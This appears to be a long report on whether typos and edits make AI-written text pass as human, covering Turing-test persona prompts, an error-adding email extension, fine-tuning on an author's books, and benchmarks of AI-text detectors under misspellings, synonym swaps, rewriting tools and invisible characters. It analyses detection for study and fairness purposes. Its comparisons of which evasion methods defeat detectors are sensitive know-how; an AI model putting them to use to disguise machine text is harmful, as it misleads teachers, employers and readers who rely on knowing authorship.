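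Those programs needed a persona to excuse their limitations. A current language model's spelling is too accurate and its knowledge too broad to pass as human, so imitating a person requires hiding those abilities. Its text can have human-looking flaws if someone instructs it to write that way, other software edits its output, its developers train it on people's ratings, or someone trains it further on one person's writing.

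### Instructing a model to seem human

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides the best evidence on instructions. In the study, 126 students and 158 online workers took turns as judges. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Every language model had instructions to convince the judge that it was human. Some also had the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that judges were paying attention.

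The table gives the share of conversations in which the judge chose the machine over the real person. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
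| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person almost three times out of four, twice as often as without it. The students did somewhat better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life.

When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27% of conversations), with reasons such as "they had a typo". Style was also the most common reason in an earlier public test of GPT-4, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), where judges cited it for 35% of decisions. GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with the best prompt, while human participants passed in 66%.

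In the 2025 test, judges tended to be most accurate when they relied on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know, rather than on style. One judge correctly identified a person as human because the person had made an error that seemed human. Jones and Bergen point out that a model now has to feign ignorance of things that most people don't know.

Some judges took even ELIZA for a human because it didn't behave like a modern chatbot. One chose it because "I don't think AI would be so rude". Many who picked it seem to have assumed that any AI would be helpful and polite.

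The test can't show how much of GPT-4.5's success came from imperfect writing, because the persona changed the model's apparent age, interests, vocabulary and manner together. Jones and Bergen accept that style played a part but argue that superficial tricks could not have been enough, since the model had to seem more human than a real person. That argument isn't conclusive. A judge who treats slang as proof of humanity will choose whichever witness uses more of it, and a model can easily use more slang than a real student typing normally.

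A vaguer instruction had much less effect in an experiment on existing text. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models edit each one in four ways. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three edited posts without knowing that AI had changed any. They then judged whether a person had written each post without AI.

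Of these 856 judgements, 49.1% were correct, 37.7% were wrong and the rest were "don't know". Participants recognized 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the edited ones, which they called human about as often as AI. Like the readers of Alex's emails, they seem to have assumed a human author when in doubt. The share of edited posts they identified depended on both the model and its instructions:

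| Instruction to the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 3 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine the post | 45% | 32% | 39% |
| Refine it to fit LinkedIn | 46% | 36% | 41% |
| Fit LinkedIn and not sound like AI | 53% | 38% | 45% |
| Fit LinkedIn and add a new idea | 53% | 44% | 49% |

Joos and colleagues write that asking a model not to sound like AI backfired, since participants spotted those posts more often than the plainly refined ones. The data are too weak to support this, because each instruction accounts for only about 160 judgements and a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. A fairer comparison, with posts that only had to fit LinkedIn, narrows the gap to under four points. The instruction did not visibly help the posts avoid detection, nor did it make them seem significantly more trustworthy than plain refining did.

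The persona may have worked in chat, while this instruction failed on LinkedIn, because the persona described someone to imitate and the instruction only named something to avoid. To follow the instruction, a model would need accurate information about what readers currently associate with AI. The setting may also have mattered. Slang suits a chat between students, but LinkedIn posts are polished, so a rough style looks less natural there. Neither experiment tested these explanations or varied typos separately.

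### Software that adds the errors

A writer can also leave the model unchanged and add mistakes to its polished output. *Meet Sinceerly* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a browser extension that does this for email. Ben Horwitz, a Harvard student who calls it "the anti-Grammarly", built it with Anthropic's Claude.

The extension has three modes. The mildest shortens the text, introduces contractions and typically puts a typo in the first sentence. The second does the same and makes the tone more conversational. The third, called CEO, writes very short messages in lower case and sometimes adds "sent from my iPhone". It imitates a senior partner who can get away with writing "pls sned", but a trainee can use it too.

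Sinceerly is good evidence that faking errors is cheap. After a few free uses it costs $4.99, or about a cent per email for someone who sends 500. It also removes most of the small effort that might have deterred people who use AI to write from faking errors.

Gupta's account is not evidence that the errors work, because it includes no test on recipients and no number of users. Horwitz says he began the project as a joke, after too many identical AI emails, and does not expect it to become a major business.

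Adding typos also leaves the rest of the text, including the model's style, unchanged. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* that 81 people who edited AI drafts by hand to sound like themselves also could not fully remove that style.

### How training removes errors and could restore them

A language model that has only gone through pretraining, called a base model, isn't specifically trained to spell well. Suppose people misspell "definitely" as "definately" 2% of the time in the training text. A model that has learned this frequency exactly, and picks its tokens strictly by their probabilities, will also misspell the word about 2% of the time. Mistakes become more likely after a forum post full of them and less likely after a page of a contract.

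Favouring probable tokens and training on example answers then make such errors rarer. Many developers go on to train the model on people's ratings.

In the usual form of rating-based training, people compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

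new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the predicted score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a typo (odds of 1 to 9), and answers with and without typos are otherwise equally good. If raters dislike typos enough to divide those odds by 20, about 0.6% of answers will contain one. If they liked typos just as strongly, the odds would become 20 to 9, and 69% would contain one.

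The method therefore does not inherently favor polish, and training on ratings from people who prefer roughness could bring errors back. This prediction comes from the mathematics, not from measurement. Developers mostly ask raters which answer is more helpful, and the experiments on readers suggest people give lower ratings to text with errors. A company that instead asked which of two messages seemed more likely to come from a friend might collect very different ratings.

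The formula also helps explain why a model that almost never misspells a word can still do so on request. Training makes misspellings rare but leaves their probability above zero, and an instruction can raise it again.

There is some evidence that later training produces stylistic habits nobody intended. Lamba, in *The Optionality Trap*, cites Juzek and Ward, who found that the overuse of words like "delve" is hard to explain by a model's design or pretraining text alone, and that later training may play a role. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 also used the word "goblins" far too often. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, cites OpenAI's account of this as an example of a habit that arose as a side effect of training.

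### Habits that newer models have lost

A supposed sign of AI writing can come and go quickly, as the em dash did. Goedecke reports in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as its predecessor, and that GPT-4.1 used even more. People began to treat the dash as proof that a chatbot had written the text, and some writers stopped using it.

The newest models also use few em dashes. For the September 2026 study, Druck and his colleagues compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. An October update, Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), added Claude Opus 5.5, which used them 99% less often than Claude Opus 5. Since Opus 5 used about as many as people did, Opus 5.5 uses roughly one for every hundred in human writing.

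An em dash is thus now evidence of a human author, at least when the alternative is one of these models, which reverses the rule some readers learned in 2024. The writer described earlier who replaced good em dashes with commas now punctuates more like the latest chatbots than before. But readers can't usually tell which model a suspected cheat would have used, and older models remain in use, so a dash in a single email proves little either way.

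The models have lost one habit, but their writing still differs from people's in other ways. Graphite counted 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as people do, only 4% fewer than for Opus 5. The phrase "this matters", for example, is 116 times as common in Opus 5.5's writing as in human articles. By one measure, the overall difference between Claude's word choice and that of human writers fell by 19%, while the difference for Astra was 8% larger than for its predecessor.

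A comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reported in a Chinese technology article, 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The company put the same 900 questions to different models. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply. Its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged about one per 20 replies, and its replies were 43% shorter. Yet Fable 5.2 was estimated to have only a 25% chance of seeming the more natural of the two. Anthropic has not said which change in training removed the dashes.

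Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, notes that Graphite is a digital marketing agency and that it gave every model the same prompt, which did not ask for human-sounding text. Graphite's figures therefore show how models write by default, not how well a model could avoid its usual habits if asked, and none of them concerns typos. They do show that a developer can reverse a conspicuous habit from one version to the next. A default of spotless spelling could presumably change as quickly, though few customers would want it to.

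### Training a model on one author's books

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could give a model a particular author's style. Several AI models and a group of writers who had, or were studying for, a master's degree in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. In one condition, the models worked from the same instructions as the human writers. In the other, which covered 30 of the 50, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works.

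The detector Pangram, which scores text using patterns learned from examples, flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, 3% of those by fine-tuned models, and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the passages written from instructions alone and none of those by fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning also changed readers' preferences. Readers trained in creative writing had preferred the human passages to the instructed models' passages by ratios of between six and eight to one. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI passage about 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for likeness to the author. For general readers, the figures were 70% and 80%. Clichés explained part of the trained readers' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning, but had no measurable role afterwards.

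This experiment tested literary style, not typos. The models learned from books that editors had already corrected, so they had few errors to copy. Their text was clean, and it escaped the detectors because it lacked the usual patterns of AI prose. Adding typos to chatbot text does nearly the opposite, since it introduces errors and leaves those patterns in place.

The method is affordable. Training a model and generating the text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. But it may not work for ordinary people, because few of them have written several books. Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed a price of $25 per million tokens, so even the author whose model cost the least supplied close to a million tokens, while the forty old emails from the letting agent might contain 3,000. The amount of text made no clear difference to readers' preferences within the range they tested,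 but the smallest amount in that range was far more than forty emails.

In principle, a model trained on the agent's unedited emails would learn to make the same kinds of errors as the agent, such as "bolier". A general instruction to add typos would not achieve this.

### Whether artificial errors look real

Turing's warning about the wrong sort of mistake applies to typos as well as arithmetic. Artificial errors can differ from human ones in type, position and frequency.

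The e-bike experiment imitated human typing slips, which come from using hands on a keyboard. A writer who thinks "definately" is correct, by contrast, will probably spell it that way every time. Phones and email programs now correct many slips before anyone sends them, so the ones that remain are probably more often real words, such as "form" for "from". A program that writes "teh" may be imitating a slip that was more common in text thirty years ago.

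A model's errors can match a person's in number but not in kind. When students in New Zealand judged survey answers, the rewritten ChatGPT answers had a believable number of mistakes, but these included one-word sentences such as "Therefore.", which a person is unlikely to write by mistake.

Such differences may hardly matter to a reader who has only one message. Realistic slips did not help the e-bike chatbot, but simple invented ones helped Angela once it corrected them.

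Someone who can compare many messages is harder to fool. Turing gave an example that suggests why, in answer to a different objection. An analogue calculating machine gives slightly inexact answers, so a digital computer imitating one should vary its value for pi. It could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%. Any of these answers is believable alone, but a computer that gave 3.12 every time would soon be recognised as digital.

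The same reasoning applies to a tool that typically puts its typo in the first sentence. Suppose it does so in 90% of emails, and that a person's single typo is equally likely to fall in any of an email's six sentences. The tool is then 5.4 times as likely as the person to produce a first-sentence typo, and about 4,600 times as likely to produce one in five emails in a row. The tenant with one email about the boiler has almost no evidence, but a company that receives thousands of applications could find the pattern by counting where the typos fall, until the tool's maker changed their position.

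## Benchmarks of AI-text detectors on imperfect text

Most detectors compute a score from all the words in a text and do not check for typos specifically, so an error matters only if it changes that score. The size of the change depends on the type of detector.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and record the probability that the model gave each token. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes one that averages the logarithms of these probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of AI. The same information can be expressed as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6. For a text of N tokens:

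average surprisal = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^(average surprisal)

A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A fluency-based detector marks text with low perplexity as machine-written.

In an invented example, a text has 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 nats, so its total surprisal is 200 nats and its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. The writer then misspells three words, each of which had been one token of 2 nats. Each misspelled word splits into three tokens that together have 15 nats. The text now has 200 − 6 + 45 = 239 nats over 106 tokens, an average of 2.25, and its perplexity is about 9.5.

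Whether such a rise changes the verdict depends on how predictable the original text was. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports average perplexities, measured with the model LLaMA 7B, of 9.1 for human texts, 5.0 for GPT-4 and 3.4 for ChatGPT. Three misspellings like those in the example would raise the perplexity of 100 tokens of ChatGPT's prose from 3.4 to about 4.7, which is about half the human average. But text from another model, MPT, averaged 14.0, so it was less predictable than human writing even without added typos.

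Real spelling errors can have a smaller effect than the invented ones. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, added spelling errors to 60 Russian documents, some written by humans and some by machines. Average surprisal changed by 0.12 nats in the median document, about half as much as in the example. Replacing em dashes changed it by only 0.002 nats, so avoiding dashes hardly helps writers evade this kind of detector.

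### Allowing for an unusual subject

A detector that relies on perplexity alone can misclassify AI text as human when the subject is unusual. For example, a chatbot's story about a boiler that wants to be a trombone will contain improbable words. Two widely used methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, allow for this by comparing the text with a model's predictions at each point.

Fast-DetectGPT assumes that machine text sits near a peak of probability, so that most changes to its words would make it less probable. Human text is less likely to sit near such a peak. An older method, DetectGPT, tested this by changing words many times and scoring each version. Fast-DetectGPT instead uses the probabilities that a model gives to alternative tokens at each position:

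score = (log-probability of the text − average log-probability of alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

A text with a log-probability of −200 scores 3.3 if the alternatives average −250 with a standard deviation of 15. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports average scores of 4.56 for 100 machine texts and −0.24 for 100 human ones. A typo usually lowers the score because it makes the text less probable.

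Binoculars uses two similar language models. It divides the text's average surprisal by a second average, which measures how surprising one model finds the other's predictions:

score = average surprisal of the text / average surprisal of one model at the other's predictions

The trombone story might average 3 nats, which would look human by perplexity alone. If the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions for that text is 3.6 nats, the score is 3/3.6, or 0.83. A person's story on the same subject might average 3.5 nats and score 0.97. One of Shill and Nandi's tests classified texts scoring below 0.869 as machine-written. A misspelling mainly raises the numerator, because the denominator depends on the models' predictions and not on what the writer typed, so it tends to make the text look more human by the Binoculars score too.

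### Learning from labelled examples

Trained classifiers learn from labelled human and machine texts and have no built-in rule that surprising words indicate a human author. Some research classifiers adapt RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Another, RADAR, learned to recognize machine text while a second program learned to paraphrase that text to evade detection.

The commercial detector Pangram is also a trained classifier. Its developers pair human texts with closely matching machine texts and retrain it on difficult examples. Accounts differ on how its competitor GPTZero works. Epoch AI, a research group, writes that GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much surprisal varies within a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes the early 2026 version as a neural classifier trained on human and machine texts.

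A typo can raise or lower a classifier's score, depending on the texts it was trained on. In Kirichenko's experiment, spelling errors reversed about 0.1% of the decisions of a classifier based on 22 stylistic features, and replacing em dashes reversed none. Formatting could matter more. Removing only the bold type from one machine-written document changed the verdict from confidently machine-written to human-written in all six versions of the classifier that Kirichenko could apply to it.

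### What RAID found in 2024

RAID is a public benchmark with more than six million machine texts by 11 models, in eight kinds of writing, from news to recipes. Dugan and colleagues altered the texts in 11 ways and tested 12 detectors. They set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, although one detector could not reach that rate.

For the misspelling test, they used a list of common misspellings and misspelled a fifth of the listed words in each text, choosing the ones they expected to have the most effect. They left words like "the" alone because people rarely misspell them. The table shows the share of machine texts that six of the detectors caught.

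| Detector | Unaltered | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 78.6% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 78.0% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 56.7% | 39.5% |

Four of the six detectors lost less than three percentage points to misspellings. The largest loss, 17.2 points, was for a 2019 classifier trained only on text from GPT-2, a model much weaker than ChatGPT. Originality, a commercial detector, lost 6.4 points to misspellings but 75.7 when letters were replaced with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. Grouping both as "small changes to letters" and averaging the results would make misspellings seem far more effective than they were.

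Which model wrote the text affected detection much more than spelling did. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but 45% of those by the basic version of MPT. Changing how the model picked tokens could also lower detectors' scores by up to 38 points.

RAID is now mainly of historical interest because its machine texts come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and the researchers ran GPTZero and Originality in January 2024. It also set the detectors' cut-off using unaltered human texts, then measured how often they caught altered machine texts. People make typos too, so a fair test should also add typos to the human texts.

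### Altering the human texts as well

In October 2026, Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on texts from two collections, RAID and DetectRL, making the same changes to human and machine texts. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each collection. They used half of the unaltered human documents to set each cut-off at a 1% false-positive rate, and checked it on the other half.

Misspellings in the RAID documents made little difference to any of the nine detectors. The table shows the share of machine texts that each of six detectors caught, and includes results for replacing words with synonyms.

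| Detector | Unaltered | Misspelled | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 72% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 69% | 65% | 22% |
| Lastde | 41% | 34% | 9% |
| Average log-likelihood | 21% | 19% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 22% | 16% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT | 23% | 21% | 17% |

The detectors flagged at most 1% of the misspelled human documents, about the same as before the misspellings were added. When both the human and machine texts contained misspellings, every detector's AUROC stayed within about 0.01 of its original value. A few typos therefore did not hide machine texts well or cause more false accusations.

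However, the test misspelled only about 1% of words, and 22% of documents contained no words it could misspell. In the invented 100-token text, a single misspelling, rather than three, would raise perplexity only from 7.4 to about 8.1.

DetectRL suggests that more extensive changes to a text can reduce detection. It has no matching test of common misspellings, but its changes to characters cut detection by Binoculars from 73% to 25% and by Fast-DetectGPT from 65% to 15%. Detection by RADAR fell less, from 41% to 29%. These changes may not resemble the errors people make. Still, the RAID results don't rule out that enough misspelling would affect a detector.

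Invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen and can get into text when someone copies it, had a very different effect from typos. When Shill and Nandi added them throughout the RAID documents, the detector based on average log-likelihood flagged 98% of the human ones. Its AUROC seemed to rise from 0.75 to almost 1 when altered machine texts were compared with unaltered human texts, but it was only 0.58 when both were altered. The characters made both human and machine texts look machine-written, probably because a long series of identical characters is easy to predict.

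Software can remove invisible characters before a detector sees the text. This restored 97% of the documents exactly and returned every detector to its original performance. Cleaning also reversed most of the effect of look-alike letters and extra spaces. It did not undo misspellings or synonyms, because both are ordinary visible text.

### Misspellings in a newer detector

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) also tests a detector on text with typos. The detector compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling its sentences. La Cava and Tagarelli expected shuffling to disrupt machine text more than human text, because language models connect each sentence closely to the ones before it. The comparison might be less sensitive to typos than perplexity alone, since the same typos appear in both versions.

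Misspellings made almost no difference to how many machine-written RAID texts the detectors missed. Luminol missed 2.8% of the misspelled texts and 3.1% of the unaltered ones, Fast-DetectGPT missed 5.0% and 4.4%, and Binoculars missed 0.7% and 1.7%. Binoculars did better than Luminol on both sets, though it is older. La Cava and Tagarelli altered only the machine texts, so we can't tell from their results whether typos change how often people are falsely flagged.

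Both studies used RAID, but Binoculars missed under 2% of unaltered machine texts in this study and 26% in Shill and Nandi's. The studies used different samples of texts, and Shill and Nandi set a cut-off for a 1% false-positive rate across all kinds of writing. Such choices can affect a detector's apparent accuracy far more than a few typos do.

### Changing the words

Writers who try to sound less like a chatbot often use synonyms, although these are not errors. Shill and Nandi used a program to replace about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms. This cut detection by Binoculars from 74% to 30% (see the earlier table), and other methods based on probability also lost more than half of their detections. Machine text consists largely of probable words, so replacing them usually makes the text less predictable.

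Synonym substitution lowered the AUROC of the two trained classifiers much less, by 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for RoBERTa. But at the 1% false-positive rate, the share of machine texts detected fell from 24% to 16% for RADAR and from 23% to 17% for RoBERTa. Even after the substitution, Binoculars detected more machine texts than either classifier.

La Cava and Tagarelli found a similar contrast between typos and synonyms. With synonyms, Binoculars missed 70% of machine texts and Luminol missed 32%. The contrast is partly due to the number of words changed. Shill and Nandi's synonym test changed about twenty times as many words as their misspelling test, so the contrast does not show that one synonym hides machine text better than one typo.

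These substitutions also differ from the edits in Mezeklieva's experiment, where many people replaced formal words with plainer ones. Plain words are often more probable, so an edit that reassures a reader may make the sentence more predictable to a language model.

### Rewriting a text to sound human

A full rewrite changes words, sentence structure and length together. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, asked the model Mistral-7B to rewrite machine texts three times to sound more human and less robotic. A RoBERTa classifier still flagged 95% of them.

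The paper's figures show that the share of texts the classifier flagged fell from 100% to 95% after rewriting, and the average score fell slightly. The paper nevertheless says that the rewritten texts became easier to detect, based on a measure of verb variety that rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. However, the rewritten texts contained only 18 verbs on average, compared with 62 in the human ones. Shorter texts have fewer chances to repeat a verb, so length may explain much of the difference.

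A more serious problem with the 95% figure is that, at the same cut-off, the classifier also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts, which were research abstracts. A much stricter cut-off removed those false positives, but the classifier then caught only 1.2% of machine texts. It had learned to flag formal writing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a reliable detector would recognize the rewritten texts.

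Shill and Nandi tested the effect of rewriting text with a paraphrasing program. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 68%, although its AUROC, which measures performance across all cut-offs, rose from 0.85 to 0.93. The program also left traces in human writing, and Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human documents, compared with 1% of the originals.

Commercial rewriting tools sold as a way to avoid detectors can be much more effective. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite or replace 642 published abstracts. GPTZero and a 2026 version of Pangram each flagged most of the AI versions, but 4% or fewer after one commercial tool had rewritten them. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten texts still had the right scientific meaning, so some may have been useless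 as abstracts.

A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas (2025) reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that Pangram still worked well on text from a different rewriting tool, but that GPTZero and Originality were vulnerable to it. Neither result applies to rewriting in general, because the tools, texts and detector versions all differed. Developers also update detectors in response to rewriting tools. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues tested a version of Pangram already trained on the output of such tools.

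Simply asking for natural writing did much less to evade detection. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to make abstracts sound more human as it polished them, yet Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of the lightest rewrites and GPTZero 38 to 49%. Imitating a particular person is more effective. Epoch AI showed three models from 2026 five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in that style. Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality 18%. For scientific writing, the three detectors missed between 24 and 29%. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books, as described earlier, made its text even harder to detect.

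### Commercial detectors

An influential 2023 evaluation of 14 AI-text detectors found them neither accurate nor reliable, but newer commercial tools do far better, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. People have since cited results from the detector Pangram as evidence that AI wrote prize-winning fiction, newspaper columns and posts by the Pope.

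The audit by Jabarian and Imas shows how much detectors can differ. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write matching ones. The table gives the percentage of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Kind of writing | GPTZero | Originality | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 31 |
| Blogs | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65 |
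| News | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 78 |
| Novels | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Restaurant reviews | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 52 |
| Résumés | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69 |

Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI passages in any category, Originality under 5% and GPTZero at most 7%. When Jabarian and Imas limited false positives to at most 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text well.

These results somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and kind of writing using the same passages on which they then tested it. A university couldn't do this, since it doesn't know which submissions are AI-written. Jabarian and Imas expect the results to change as models, detectors and rewriting tools develop, and recommend regular audits.

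Later checks used the detectors' own verdicts. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality on 495 human passages by 99 authors, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI, while Originality flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. Of 297 AI passages generated with a short, ordinary prompt, Pangram missed none, Originality one and GPTZero two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a perfect score for both Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 new AI texts.

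A detector that makes no errors in a sample can still make them on other texts. One that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would have about a 13% chance of flagging none in a random sample of 200. RAID has also been public since 2024, and Dugan and colleagues warned that developers might tailor detectors to it.

None of these commercial audits added typos to otherwise unchanged AI text. RAID is still the best evidence on how typos affect GPTZero and Originality, but it tested versions from almost three years ago. The newer audits show that the best commercial detectors now recognize plain AI text very well, but not how many misspellings it would take to reduce their accuracy.

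### How much text a detector needs

Most of these tests used passages much longer than the tenant's email about the boiler. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR detected more of the machine texts than it had at full length, but it also flagged 61% of the human ones. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's performance declined little on passages under 50 words, while GPTZero and Originality were unsuitable for them.

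The agent's email has only 13 words. Suppose a model splits it into 16 tokens averaging 2 nats each, and writing "it's" for "its" adds one token and 6 nats. The total rises from 32 nats over 16 tokens to 38 nats over 17, which raises the perplexity from 7.4 to about 9.3. That one apostrophe would affect perplexity nearly as much as three misspellings in the 100-token example. It could change a detector's verdict, but a verdict on such a short email would mean little even without the error.

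### Who gets falsely flagged

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair concerns second-language writers. Santiago Schnell's 2026 article, also called *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Liang's team ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one detector flagged 89.

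Limited vocabulary and simple sentences can make a text predictable even when it contains mistakes. When the researchers used AI to reword the essays, the detectors classified more of them as human, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. Schnell warns that these figures may not apply to current detectors.

More recent evidence is mixed. Kirichenko cites a 2026 comparison by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 systems still labeled English learners' essays as machine-written more often. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by second-language writers, before and after a professional editor corrected each one. Because they compared two versions of the same manuscript rather than different groups of writers, the topic and author stayed the same and little changed except the English.

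For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, five of the detectors wrongly flagged these shares:

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The four simplest probability-based methods flagged nearly every manuscript in both versions. With their usual cut-offs, they were useless for this kind of writing.

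Editing increased false positives with Fast-DetectGPT but reduced them with the trained classifier MAGE. The editors changed word choice and clarity as well as grammar, so the results do not isolate the effect of errors. Park and colleagues tested only publicly available research detectors, not Pangram or GPTZero. One of the researchers works for the editing company that provided the manuscripts.

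Detectors may also wrongly flag formal writing more often. In Kirichenko's Russian collection, the trained classifier typically flagged 6.6% of human scientific texts, compared with 3.8% of human texts overall. The scientific texts were all from one genre, however, so formality may not be the reason. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged short reviews more often than résumés, which are more formal, perhaps because the reviews contained less text.

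Karr and colleagues found no false positives among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some researchers may have used AI for the later abstracts, so these flags are not necessarily mistakes. The rates varied greatly by subject, with Pangram flagging 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts.

How people read a detector's verdicts can also make false accusations more likely. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both rarely labeled human essays "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI use raised Pangram's false-positive rate considerably. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and also accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. Schnell points out that a result such as "98% AI-generated"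 is also ambiguous, because a teacher could take it as the chance that AI wrote the essay or as the share of the essay that looks like AI.

### Whether typos protect an honest writer

An honest student might add a few typos to avoid a false accusation, but would gain little if the detector is good. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and typos halve that rate, 200 honest students would have to add typos, and risk looking careless, to prevent one false flag.

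Deliberate errors may help a writer more against a poor detector, but their effect is unpredictable. Park and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT flagged unedited manuscripts less often than edited ones, while MAGE did the opposite. A student rarely knows which detector a teacher will use, or which version. The results on TOEFL essays suggest that errors do little to prevent flagging when the rest of the writing is simple and predictable.

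Writers who leave their own errors in may be less likely to be flagged as AI than those who ask a chatbot to fix them. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after Gemini polished them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. There is no reason to think that adding typos to the originals would have helped. Gemini did more than correct grammar, so an ordinary spelling checker is probably less risky.

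A correct detection can still lead to an unfair accusation. The detectors correctly flagged that AI had changed the wording of those polished abstracts, but they could not determine whose ideas and analysis the abstracts contained. Karr and colleagues recommend that teachers look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work before deciding. An honest student can prepare by keeping drafts, which are much better evidence of authorship than spelling mistakes.

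## Laboratory tests of watermarks under typos and edits

The detectors in the previous section judge a text by its style. A watermark detector tests for a pattern that a chatbot's operator built into the model's word choices. Typos can therefore help watermarked text evade detection only by damaging that pattern, regardless of how human they look.

### The green-list watermark

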